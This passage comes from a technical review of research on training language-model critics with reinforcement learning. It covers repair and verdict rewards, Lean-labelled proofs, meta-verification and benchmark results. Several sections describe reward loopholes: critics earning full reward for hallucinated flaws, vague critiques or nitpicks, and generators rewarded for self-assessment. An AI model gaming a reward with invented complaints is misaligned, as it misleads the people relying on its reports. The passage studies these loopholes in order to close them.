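One of the paper's sample critiques shows how a false complaint could earn the reward. The task was to check whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number, but the generator's code added up selected elements and returned the total. The critique wrongly said that the code checked for odd numbers at odd positions and even numbers at even positions. However, it was right that the code was incorrect, and its advice to test each odd position directly was also right. A generator that followed this advice could pass the tests, and the critique would then earn full reward.

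CTRL's best-known result is a 106.1% relative improvement on CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems. In absolute terms, the generator went from solving about 8% of the problems to about 16% after five rounds of critique and revision:

| Rounds of critique and revision | Problems solved | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.88% | – | – |
| 1 | 11.76% | 3.88 | 49% |
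| 2 | 14.18% | 6.30 | 80% |
| 3 | 15.15% | 7.27 | 92% |
| 5 | 16.24% | 8.36 | 106% |

Nearly half the gain came in the first round, while the fourth and fifth rounds together added about one point. Without critic training, the same model reached only 9.21% after five rounds of criticising its own work. With GPT-4o as the critic, it reached 12.48%. Most of the improvement therefore came from critic training rather than from the loop of critique and revision.

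The gains were smaller on easier benchmarks. Five rounds raised the generator's score from 30.5% to 33.4% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.7% on MBPP+, which tests basic programming. The same critic raised the CodeContests score of GPT-4o, a stronger model it had never trained with, from 20.6% to 25.5% in five rounds, a relative gain of 23.5%. On LiveCodeBench, however, GPT-4o scored higher with the untrained critic (35.5%) than with the trained one (34.1%).

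CTRL also made critiques less likely to break correct code. Xie and colleagues report that one round of criticism turned 0.85% of solutions from right to wrong and repaired 4.73%, raising the pass rate from 7.88% to 11.76%. These figures add up only if the percentages are shares of all solutions. Since only 7.88% of solutions were right to begin with, the critic broke about 11% of those. The untrained critic broke 23%, and the critic with preparatory training but no reinforcement learning broke 38%.

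Those figures count only the false alarms that did harm. If the critic rejects a sound function and the generator makes a harmless change, the critique earns full reward. So reinforcement learning did little to improve CTRL's verdicts. Preparatory training raised the F1 score of its verdicts on CodeContests, averaged over passing and failing solutions, from 61.2% to 68.6%, and reinforcement learning then added only half a point. Poor verdicts matter when the critic is in use, because revision stops as soon as it accepts a solution. In the `n_lists` example, the critic that accepts the flawed function but suggests a loop would earn the repair reward in training, but in use the generator would stop before acting on the suggestion.

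### Rewarding both

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, traced what happens to a critic's verdicts when training rewards only repairs. Using Qwen2.5-3B and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they compared three versions of the repair reward:

- 1 if the revised answer is right, and 0 otherwise.
- The change in correctness: 1 for a repair, 0 for no change and −1 for spoiling a right answer.
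- 1 for a repair, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

Under the first two rewards, the critic became too conservative. It encouraged the generator to keep its answers, so fewer right answers were changed to wrong ones, but few wrong answers were corrected. This similarity is expected because, for any given original answer, the two rewards differ by a constant, which cancels out when training compares critiques of that answer with one another. Under the third reward, the critic became too aggressive. It led the generator to correct more wrong answers but still to change too many right ones to wrong. In every case, the critic's verdicts improved on either right or wrong answers and got worse on the other kind.

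The share of first answers that are already correct may explain much of this. The 3B generator gets about two-thirds of GSM8K right unaided, so leaving the answer unchanged usually earns the reward. That strategy is a bad one on CodeContests, where more than 90% of the first solutions are wrong, which might be why CTRL's simple reward worked as well as it did.

Critique-RL splits training into two stages. Stage I trains discrimination, the ability to tell sound answers from flawed ones, and maximises the average of

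verdict reward − β × KL(current critic, starting critic)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the critic's output probabilities have moved from those of an earlier version. The penalty keeps training stable. Stage II trains helpfulness, the ability to get answers repaired, while trying to preserve what Stage I taught. It maximises the average of

repair reward + β₁ × verdict reward − β₂ × KL(current critic, Stage I critic)

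The main text sets β₁ to 0.2 and an appendix gives 0.9, but the researchers found that results were not sensitive to these settings.

They trained critics from Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, each paired with a generator of the same size, and also trained critics with CTRL's reward for comparison. For the 7B models, one round of critique and revision gave these results:

| Benchmark | Correct, no critic | Correct, CTRL | Correct, Critique-RL | Relative gain of Critique-RL over no critic | Verdict accuracy, CTRL | Verdict accuracy, Critique-RL |
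|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 45.7% | 53.9% | 58.4% | 28% | 71.4% | 85.2% |
| GSM8K | 75.7% | 81.4% | 87.7% | 16% | 83.4% | 90.4% |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 63.4% | 65.0% | 65.8% | 4% | 71.7% | 78.1% |

The verdicts improved more than the final answers did. Some of the gain over having no critic came before any reinforcement learning, since a 7B critic that had only imitated examples already raised accuracy on MATH to 51.8%. Still, training a critic compared well with training the generator or sampling more answers from it. When Xi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the 7B generator, it solved 49.8% of MATH, and taking the most common of 12 answers raised that to 56.8%. Generating one answer, critiquing it and revising it once gave higher accuracy than taking the most common of 12.

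Keeping the verdict reward seems to matter more than the order of the stages. On MATH, the 3B generator reached 48.6% with the full method, 47.6% when training skipped Stage I and used the combined reward throughout, and 46.1% with CTRL. Dropping only the verdict reward and the KL penalty from Stage II gave 47.3%, and verdict accuracy fell from 82.8% to 77.7%. A second pass through both stages raised the full method's result to 51.0% and verdict accuracy to 86.5%. Repeated critique and revision at inference time also kept improving the 3B generator's answers.

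Critique-RL's verdicts were much weaker on unfamiliar problems. The researchers paired the 7B critic with a 72B generator on TheoremQA, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions that the critic had not trained on. The generator answered 21.4% of the questions correctly alone and 23.5% with the critic. The critic's verdicts were correct 46.6% of the time, more than double the 21.1% for the critic trained with CTRL's reward. But a critic that rejected every answer would have scored 79%, and one that accepted every answer would have scored almost exactly the same as the CTRL critic.

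Other researchers have combined or weighted the rewards differently. *RefCritic* (2025), published three months before Critique-RL, rewards correct verdicts and successful repairs together. *ReCrit* (2026) gives a separate weight to each of the four possible outcomes of criticism. It gives the strongest reward for correcting a wrong answer and a weaker one for keeping a right answer. The strongest penalty is for making a right answer wrong. The penalty for leaving a wrong answer wrong is small, because a large one could teach the model to revise answers blindly.

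Such weights can lose their effect in training. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so if all the critiques in a group are of the same answer, rewards of 0.2 and 0 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. Critique-RL uses RLOO, a related method that skips this division.

Under all of these combinations, a vague critique such as "Rewrite this more carefully" still earns the maximum reward if the verdict is right and the revision works. A critique can also add any number of hallucinated flaws and nitpicks to one correct complaint without losing reward, as long as the generator still produces a correct revision.

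### Critics that change with the generator

CTRL and Critique-RL train the critic against a fixed generator. If the generator is also learning, its mistakes change, and advice that once helped may become redundant or misleading. *No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ECHO, which trains both models together on tasks such as shopping on a simulated website. The generator makes an attempt, and an external program scores it from 0 to 1. The critic sees the attempt and its score and writes eight critiques. The generator tries again with each critique, and GRPO then updates both models.

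The critic's reward depends on the score before the critique, s₀, and the score after it, s₁:

reward = ln((1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1))

Unlike the earlier repair rewards, ECHO's reward gives credit for partial progress, and it gives the most to critiques that find the last small faults in a nearly perfect attempt. Raising a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. The corresponding drop in score earns a negative reward of the same size. Replacing this reward with the plain difference in scores lowered a 4B generator's final result from 90.0 to 86.7 on the shopping task and from 82.9 to 78.6 on simulated science experiments.

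ECHO raised that generator's average over four kinds of task to 77.9, from 70.6 with ordinary GRPO and no critic. With a frozen critic the average was about 69.5, slightly worse than with no critic. Li and colleagues attribute this to the critic going stale. However, the frozen critic appears not to have been trained as a critic, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of keeping a critic current from the benefit of training it at all.

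*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) trains critics for creative writing and research reports, where no program can test the answer. Its reward, TAIScore, is a score from 1 to 10 given by a judge model, gpt-oss-120B, which reads the task, first draft, critique and revision together. The judge considers whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the generator followed the advice, whether the targeted aspect improved, and whether everything stayed true to the task. TAIScore credits a critique for improvement in the aspect it targeted, whereas CTRL's reward credits it for any improvement that follows.

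In a control experiment on WritingBench, a writing benchmark scored out of 100, an 8B generator improved its drafts by 0.97 points when it revised them without a critique. The gain was 1.01 points with generic advice, 0.55 with critiques written for other drafts, and 2.78 with critiques from the TAIScore critic, each matched to its own draft. About a third of the 2.78-point gain would therefore have happened without a critique, and a reward based only on the quality of the revision does not separate that part from the critique's contribution.

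Kim, Khalifa and colleagues then trained the generator to prefer its successful revisions to its first drafts, using critics trained with different rewards:

| Critic | Generator's WritingBench score after training |
|---|---|
| None (generator before training) | 72.33 |
| gpt-oss-120B, without critic training | 75.41 |
| 8B, rewarded for the critique's apparent quality | 75.18 |
| 8B, rewarded for a better revision | 75.63 |
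| 8B, TAIScore | 75.96 |
| 8B, TAIScore, retrained as the generator improved | 76.72 |

With the same amount of training data, retraining the critic in three rounds scored about 0.8 points higher than training it once (last two rows). Human judges also preferred the generator from the retrained pair on 36 of 49 prompts and the other generator on 5. TAIScore's advantage over simply rewarding better revisions was only 0.3 points. This difference might not hold in a second training run, because the reported spread covers repeated outputs from one trained model, not repeated training runs.

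Training a critic with the generator it would later critique had a larger effect. The 8B generator scored 74.62 with a TAIScore critic trained with a 3B Llama generator, 75.08 with one trained with a 4B Qwen generator, and 75.96 with one trained with the 8B generator. In a separate test without training, a judge rated larger critics' critiques more highly, but generators did not follow them much better or improve much more.

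## Whether training to solve problems also trains a critic

Solving a hard problem involves noticing when one's own reasoning has gone wrong, so training a model to solve problems might also make it a good critic. If so, developers could prompt a reasoning model to review answers and skip critic training. Early results suggested this was true, but later experiments, which held the model fixed and varied only the training, mostly found that more practice at solving problems does little to improve a model's ability to check answers.

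### Reasoning models without critic training

*Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025) tested reasoning models as critics on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. The critic must find the first paragraph that contains an error, or report that there is none. The score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and on error-free ones.

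DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs, scored 75.5 after a single pass over each solution. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model of the same size, scored 45.0, and the 72B version scored 61.2. The best specialised system at the time, a 72B model trained on many labelled steps to rate each step without writing any reasoning, scored 78.3. The 32B reasoning model scored 78.6 when it judged each step in a separate call, and 82.8 when it also took a majority vote over repeated judgements.

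The researchers then tested whether this extra checking was worth the compute. Three generators wrote 64 answers to each problem in seven benchmarks, mostly of mathematics and code. Scoring models picked the best of all 64 answers, while reasoning models picked from only 8, because each of their judgements takes much more compute. The researchers estimated the compute for a call by multiplying parameters by tokens. By this measure, a 70B generator writing 1,000 tokens uses 70 trillion units, and a 7B critic writing 3,000 tokens adds 21 trillion. The two budgets match only roughly, since the match depends on the sizes of the generator and the critic.

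| Who picks the answer | Answers to pick from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 | 38.2% |
| 72B scoring model | 8 | 48.2% |
| 72B scoring model | 64 | 50.6% |
| 32B reasoning model, judging each step | 8 | 50.3% |
| 32B reasoning model, judging the whole answer | 8 | 51.1% |
| 32B reasoning model, both judgements averaged | 8 | 52.0% |

The reasoning model therefore did at least as well with 8 answers as the strongest scoring model did with 64. The paper's introduction claims a margin of 4.30% to 6.63%, but the lead over the strongest scoring model is only 1.4 points.

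The smaller 7B critic, at least, often flagged steps that contained no error. The researchers read 90 solutions in which it had flagged a step even though the final answer was right, and the flagged step contained a real error in 44% of them. This sample should have an unusually high share of mistaken flags, since a right answer usually comes from sound reasoning.

None of this isolates the effect of solver training. The reasoning models were trained differently from the chat models, but they also wrote far more before each judgement. The distilled models were trained to imitate a reasoning model, including its double-checking, and had not gone through reinforcement learning themselves.

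### Labelling proofs with Lean

Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *LeanPRM*, ran a more controlled test. They compared the effects of solver training and critic training on the same model, Qwen3-4B. For the critic training they needed proofs with a label on every step, and they got them from Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of a proof:

1. A Claude model reads a theorem and writes a proof in numbered steps. Each step pairs a sentence of ordinary mathematics with a line of Lean code. The model never sees Lean's output, so it can't go back and repair its mistakes.
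2. Lean checks the lines in order. Every step before the first failure gets the label "correct". The failing step and all later ones get "incorrect".
3. A second model call reads the error message and decides whether the mathematics was wrong or only the code. It gets one attempt to fix faulty code, and the fix counts only if the proof then passes.
4. The researchers throw out proofs that failed because of how the model had translated them into Lean. The critic trains on the ordinary sentences and never sees the code.

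One of the theorems states that, for any exponent k of at least 2, there are arbitrarily large numbers n that divide the sum of the k-th powers of their divisors. Claude used n = 1 in its proof. Lean accepted the first three steps but rejected the fourth, which required 1 to be larger than an arbitrary number. The fifth step, that 1 divides 1, is true, but it was also labeled "incorrect" because the argument had already failed.

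This produced 10,634 proofs with 152,005 labelled steps and no human annotation. The critic reads a proof, reasons about it, labels each step and gives a verdict. GRPO then trains it with this reward:

reward = 0.7 × step score + 0.3 × verdict score

The verdict score is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if not. For a sound proof, the step score is 1 if the critic marks every step correct and 0 otherwise. For a flawed proof, it is the product of two recalls: the share of correct steps that the critic marks correct, and the share of incorrect steps that it marks incorrect. Suppose a proof has six steps and goes wrong at step 5:

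| Steps marked incorrect | Recall on correct steps | Recall on incorrect steps | Step score | Verdict score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, 5 and 6 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.825 |
| 6 only | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.65 |
| All | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On a proof with both correct and incorrect steps, a critic that gives every step the same label has a recall of zero on one kind of step, so the product is zero. Marking every step correct still earns full reward on sound proofs, but nothing on flawed ones. Marking every step incorrect is the right answer only when a proof fails at its first step. If the reward had used the average of the two recalls instead, marking every step incorrect would have earned 0.65 here without reading the proofs.

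This reward is harder to earn by luck than the verdict rewards in the previous section, because the critic has to locate the error as well as judge whether one exists. The reward still doesn't depend on the critic's explanation.

### Four versions of one model

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained three versions of Qwen3-4B for 500 updates each. The first was trained to solve 19,200 mathematics problems, with a reward for each correct final answer. The second was trained to check solutions using PRM800K, which contains about 800,000 step labels written by people. The third was trained on the Lean labels. The table also includes four commercial models that were given the same instructions but that the researchers did not train.

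| Model | LeanPRM-Bench | Hard2Verify | ProcessBench | PRMBench | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no further training | 48.2 | 37.1 | 74.3 | 42.5 | 53.8 |
| Trained to solve | 48.3 | 33.6 | 71.2 | 41.5 | 52.4 |
| Trained on human labels | 60.3 | 63.1 | 83.0 | 43.3 | 57.0 |
| Trained on Lean labels | 74.7 | 72.8 | 74.9 | 47.4 | 66.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7 | 83.1 | 84.9 | 48.6 | 80.7 |
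| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3 | 81.0 | 84.5 | 47.6 | 81.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 | 48.6 | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3 | 85.5 | 79.8 | 47.1 | 83.2 |

LeanPRM-Bench, the researchers' own benchmark, credits the critic for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. PRMBench measures how often the critic finds the first error. Hard2Verify and IMO-GradingBench give sound and flawed proofs equal weight, so random verdicts would score about 50.

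Solver training raised accuracy on held-out problems from 30.0% to 47.5%. But the model's score on LeanPRM-Bench hardly changed, and its scores on all four outside benchmarks fell slightly. Critic training with either set of labels improved all five scores, although the Lean-trained model's gain on ProcessBench was tiny.

The outside benchmarks are better evidence than LeanPRM-Bench, which comes from the same pipeline as the Lean training data. Hard2Verify probably exaggerates the gains, because outputs that a program can't read count as wrong. The untrained model's score of 37.1 suggests that many of its outputs were unreadable and that training partly taught it the format. The rise from 53.8 to 66.4 on IMO-GradingBench, which uses human grades of olympiad proofs, is more informative. Even there, the practical benefit was small. When the Lean-trained critic picked one proof out of 16 attempts,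 it chose a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random pick.

The model trained on human labels did clearly better on ProcessBench, whose short solutions resemble PRM800K's. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect that their own labels are also too strict for this benchmark. Lean rejects any step that lacks a justification, whereas ProcessBench doesn't count a missing justification as an error if the solution remains valid. In a separate, longer training run, the critic flagged a step before the first real error 158 times at first, then 236 and later 379. The training data also changed between the first two counts. Some of these early flags could be what this report calls nitpicks, but the researchers have not audited them.

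### Errors in the Lean labels

The label on an English sentence can be wrong even though Lean's check of the matching formal proof is exact. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to judge a sample of proofs from before the final filtering, without showing it the labels. It disputed 1 of the 52 proofs labelled correct and found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled incorrect.

In a further audit, Opus 5 reviewed 30 flagged steps from each of several error types. Where the recorded cause was a problem with the Lean translation, such as a library theorem applied in the wrong form, it considered 77% to 93% of the steps sound, so the researchers removed those proofs. But Opus 5 also considered 13 of 30 steps sound in each of the two largest error types they kept, unjustified assumptions and invalid inequality bounds, which together make up roughly half of the remaining flawed proofs.

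A single model did the judging, and it may have missed real errors. If its judgments are mostly right, the training data often rewards a critic for objecting to a sound step, which can teach it to hallucinate flaws. The Lean-trained critic nevertheless did very well on human-graded proofs. The flawed half of LeanPRM-Bench probably contains the same kind of labeling error, so a perfect critic might not score 100.

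### What solver training does contribute

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Qwen3-4B was already a reasoning model before Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues started, so their result shows only that a further round of solver training didn't improve its checking. The gap between 45.0 and 75.5 on ProcessBench suggests that learning to reason helps a critic a great deal, even if some of the gap comes from writing more.

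Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, started from models that were not yet reasoning models. They trained three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct either to solve mathematics problems or to judge their own solutions, for 1,000 steps each. They then measured how often each version correctly judged solutions by another model:

| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
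|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the 7B model to solve problems improved its judging almost as much as training it as a critic did. Training to solve problems made no real difference to the 1.5B model's judging and made the 3B model's worse. So this training can produce a better critic, but not reliably. Three small models are too few to show whether size explains the different results.

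Models that answer questions about images show a similar decline. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested four existing models that had been trained from Qwen-2.5-VL-7B to solve visual problems. On two benchmarks that require choosing the better of two answers, the original model averaged 61.3 and the four trained models averaged between 32.3 and 59.8. A common form of the problem is overconfidence. *FABSVer* (2026) cites several studies in which models rewarded for correct answers tended to accept their own wrong solutions.

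The best explanation for all this is that learning to reason teaches a model skills that a critic needs, such as reworking a step or looking for a missed case. Once the model has these skills, rewarding it for final answers does little to improve how it judges someone else's argument.

### How well commercial models check proofs

The commercial models in the LeanPRM comparison are far stronger solvers than Qwen3-4B and much better critics of olympiad proofs, scoring 80.7 to 85.4 on IMO-GradingBench against 66.4 for the Lean-trained model. The comparison can't show whether strong solving ability is enough to make a model a good critic, because the commercial models are presumably much larger and their developers may have trained them as critics too.

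On LeanPRM-Bench, the small Lean-trained critic beat Claude Sonnet 5 and came within a point of GPT-5.6 Sol. Its familiarity with the labelling rules explains at least some of this result. In one run, all four commercial models mislabelled the same 26 of the 200 proofs. One of these proofs is meant to find two distinct numbers with a certain property but stops before finding either. The labelling rules mark the last step of an unfinished proof as incorrect, but all four models accepted every step. A separate Lean-trained critic, with about three times as much training, flagged the last step.

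*FaithSieve* (2026) also measures error detection, using olympiad-style and university-level proofs that GPT-4o wrote and experts labelled. GPT-5.4 gave the right verdict on 88.3% of the olympiad proofs, but got both the verdict and the location of the first error right on only 72.3%. For 16% of the proofs, it correctly concluded that something was wrong but pointed to the wrong place. The FaithSieve system, which has GPT-5.4 review smaller units of the proof and gather formal evidence, raised the two figures to 93.7% and 81.4%. GPT-4o is an old model, so its mistakes may be easier to catch than those of current models.

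A model that is better at solving problems isn't always better at judging solutions. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that the best cheap open-weight models agreed with pass-or-fail grades as well as frontier models did, at 1% to 10% of the cost.

### Critic training can improve problem-solving

Transfer from judging to solving looks more dependable than the reverse. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on programming problems but turned 20% of the problems into judging tasks. In these tasks, the model read a problem and a program and was rewarded for correctly judging whether the program was right. A program counted as right if it passed more than 80% of the tests, so some programs labeled right had bugs. For the remaining problems, the model wrote its own program, and its reward was the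 share of tests the program passed.

| Share of judging tasks (4B model) | Average coding score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 44.8 |
| 0% | 45.7 |
| 20% | 47.2 |
| 50% | 46.2 |
| 100% | 44.5 |

With the same amount of training data, replacing a fifth of the solving practice with judging practice raised the average score by 1.5 points for the 4B model and 1.7 for the 8B model. The 4B model also improved on logic puzzles, scoring 52.8% against 48.8% with solving practice alone. The main reported gain, from 56.6 to 59.0 on LiveCodeBench, should be treated with some caution because Ruan and colleagues used that benchmark to choose which version of the model to keep. Training only on judging made the model slightly worse at coding.

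Chen and colleagues got a better result from judging practice alone. Across six mathematics benchmarks, their judging-only models averaged 21.7%, 29.5% and 38.4% at the three sizes, while the models trained to solve averaged 20.2%, 28.5% and 38.9%. The 7B judging-only model also used about a quarter as many tokens. Alternating between the two kinds of training gave the highest average at 1.5B and 7B. Their models judged their own solutions and had not yet learned to reason at length, while Ruan and colleagues started from reasoning models and had them judge another model's programs. Either difference could explain why judging practice alone was enough only for Chen and colleagues.

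To find out why practice at judging helps, Chen and colleagues gave the models partly finished solutions with planted mistakes and asked them to continue. The model trained to judge solutions recovered significantly more often than the one trained to solve problems, which did only marginally better than the original model. Critic training therefore seems to help a model catch and fix its errors partway through a solution.

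Wang and colleagues trained LLaVA-Critic-R1 only on judging tasks. The model saw an image, a question and two answers, and 90% of its reward depended on choosing the answer that people or a GPT model had preferred. The other 10% was for reasoning in the required format. It never had to name a flaw, so it is a critic only in a loose sense. After training on 40,000 examples, its average score over a wide set of visual benchmarks rose from 54.3 to 57.4, which the paper reports as a 5.7% gain. That average includes two judging benchmarks, but the gain is still about 3 points without them.

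Part of the improvement came from learning to think before answering. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the model only for following that format, its image reasoning score rose from 42.1 to 43.9, about half of the full gain to 45.8. Practice at judging answers also improved the model on general questions about images, where the format reward alone made it slightly worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this second gain to better perception, since comparing two answers requires checking both against the image.

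Critic training that makes a model a better solver doesn't guarantee that it can usefully critique its own answers. Ruan and colleagues had their 4B model write 10 programs per problem and critique each one 64 times, then kept the program with the most favourable verdicts. This brought no improvement, which they attribute to the critic seeing only the finished program and not the reasoning behind it. LLaVA-Critic-R1, by contrast, used pairwise comparisons to choose among 128 of its own answers and raised its score on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, from 30.6 to 44.1, compared with 32.9 when taking the most common answer. The pairwise format may also matter, since in *$V_1$* (2026), models trained to compare two programs selected better ones than models trained to score them singly.

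The order of training matters if one model is to both solve problems and judge answers. Wang and colleagues got their best solver by training a model first as a solver and then as a critic. The critic training raised its judging score from 57.2 to 64.9 and slightly improved its answers. When they trained a model as a critic first, the solver training that followed lowered its judging score from 68.1 to 62.9 and barely improved its answers.

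## Checking the critic's complaints during training

A verdict reward credits a critic for a correct judgement even when its reasons are wrong, and a repair reward credits it when a revision succeeds by luck. Developers can avoid both problems by checking the critic's complaints directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, November 2025) did this for a critic of mathematical proofs. Training a generator to write proofs in ordinary language required a critic because no program can reliably check such proofs. A critic that invents flaws would lead the generator to fix problems that don't exist.

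### A reward that covers only the score

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 competition problems, had a DeepSeek model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a severe gap scores 0. The critic reads a problem and a proof, describes any flaws, and predicts the expert's score. At first its reward was

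reward = format × (1 − |predicted score − expert score|)

where format is 1 if the critique has the required layout and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the task is to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even, and the proof reads: "Write the numbers as 2k + 1 and 2k + 1. Their sum is 4k + 2, which is even." The proof covers only the case where the two numbers are equal, so the expert scores it 0. A critic might miss that error, falsely complain that 4k + 2 is odd whenever k is odd, and also score the proof 0. Its reward is 1 − |0 − 0| = 1, the same as for a critic that found the real error.

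Inventing flaws lowers the critic's reward when the proof is sound. If the proof had used 2j + 1 and 2k + 1, the expert would have scored it 1. A critic that wrongly claimed the argument fails for negative numbers and scored the proof 0 would get a reward of 1 − |0 − 1| = 0. If it called the invented flaw minor and scored the proof 0.5, it would get 0.5. So as long as the critic's scores match its complaints, the loophole exists only for flawed proofs. The false-alarm rate is measured only on sound proofs, so a low rate doesn't show whether a critic is using the loophole.

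A high catch rate doesn't show whether a critic has identified the real errors. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found that one strict grading prompt made most models reject nearly every flawed proof, but the models might have been rejecting most proofs. To check whether a model had identified the real error, the researchers needed a description of that error, which they had GPT-5 mini write using reference solutions. With the strictest of the prompts they then developed, gpt-oss-120B identified the real error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs.

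### Adding a grade for the complaints

Shao and colleagues closed the loophole in four steps:

1. They trained a first critic with the reward above.
2. Mathematicians graded that critic's critiques 0, 0.5 or 1.
3. The researchers trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. It reads the problem, the proof and the critique, and its reward has the same form as the critic's.
4. They trained the critic again, with the meta-verifier's grade as an extra factor:

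reward = format × score reward × meta-verifier's grade

The meta-verifier gives a 0 if every flaw in the critique is invented and 0.5 if only some are. If all the flaws are real, or the critique names none, the grade is 1, but it drops to 0.5 if the critique is badly worded or its score doesn't fit its complaints. This is how the rules apply to the two proofs about odd numbers, assuming that the meta-verifier makes no mistakes:

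| Proof | Complaints | Critic's score | Score reward | Meta-verifier's grade | Full reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | The two numbers may differ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Flawed | 4k + 2 can be odd (false) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Flawed | Both of these | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Flawed | None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Sound | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sound | It fails for negative numbers (false) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

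The fourth row shows a limit of the method. The meta-verifier has instructions to pass a critique with no complaints even if the proof has obvious errors, so only the score reward penalises missed flaws. Nitpicks can also pass. For example, a critic that finds the real error could add that the proof never states that k is an integer. That complaint is true but trivial, and it doesn't lower the critic's reward if the overall score still fits. The extra factor therefore targets hallucinated flaws and does little about nitpicks.

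The extra factor also changes what a critic should do when an error seems likely but it can't find one. Suppose the critic assigns probability q to the proof deserving 0 and 1 − q to it deserving 1. With the score reward alone, scoring the proof 0 earns q on average and scoring it 1 earns 1 − q, so rejecting is the better choice when q exceeds one half. With the extra factor, inventing a flaw earns nothing, and scoring the proof 0 without a complaint earns only q/2 because the score doesn't fit the critique. Scoring it 1 still earns 1 − q, so rejecting is better only when q exceeds two thirds. The new reward could therefore, in principle, lower the catch rate by discouraging rejections that the critic can't justify.

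### Whether the critiques improved

On held-out proofs, the average grade of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the critic predicted expert scores as accurately as before. This rise is the main evidence that meta-verification reduced hallucinated flaws, but the grades came from the same meta-verifier that supplied the training reward. They would probably have risen even if the complaints had become more convincing to the meta-verifier without becoming more truthful. Shao and colleagues do not report mathematicians' grades of the critiques before and after.

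The same average grade can also reflect different hallucination rates. A grade of 0.85 could mean that 15% of critiques contained only invented flaws, or that 30% mixed real flaws with invented ones. Critiques with no complaints usually get full marks, so the critic could have raised its average by accepting more proofs, but that would probably have made the scores it gave proofs less accurate. It could also have listed fewer complaints about each flawed proof, leaving fewer to be wrong. Readers might welcome that, but it wouldn't show that the critic had become better at telling real flaws from imaginary ones.

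### Labelling new proofs without experts

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts took longer to label its proofs. Shao and colleagues first showed the experts several critiques of each proof to point them to possible errors. They then automated the work:

1. The critic writes n independent critiques of a new proof.
2. The meta-verifier checks each critique that reports a flaw m times. The critique counts as confirmed if most of the checks support it.
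3. If at least k of the critiques with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no critique is confirmed, the proof gets a 1. In all other cases, the researchers discard the proof or send it to an expert.

Suppose n is 8, m is 5 and k is 2. Three critiques give the flawed proof about odd numbers a score of 0, and the other five report no errors. If the checks confirm two of the three, the proof gets the correct label, 0. If they confirm only one, the proof goes to an expert or is thrown out. If all three make the false complaint about 4k + 2 and the checks refute it, the flawed proof is incorrectly labeled 1.

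In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels "aligned well with expert judgments", but give no figure. The last case in the example suggests that the labels would be least reliable when every critique misses an error. The proof is then labelled sound, and training rewards the critic for missing the error again. More critiques make this less likely, but they won't help with a kind of error that the critic never notices.

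### Proofs that survive 64 checks

The generator starts each round of training from the critic's weights. It writes a proof followed by a critique of its own work, because Shao and colleagues had found that a generator tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate critic easily found errors. Its reward, provided that the format is right, is

reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (score reward × meta-verification grade of the self-critique)

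where the critic supplies the proof score. A sound proof that the generator recognises as sound earns 1. A proof with a fatal error earns 0.24 if the generator identifies the error and scores itself 0, but nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. The generator therefore gains by admitting a failure, but gains much more by fixing it.

For the hardest problems, the final model used pessimistic aggregation on a large scale. It wrote 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each. It then took the 64 proofs with the best average scores, paired each with eight of its critiques (preferably ones that reported flaws), and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this for up to 16 rounds, or until a proof passed all 64 checks.

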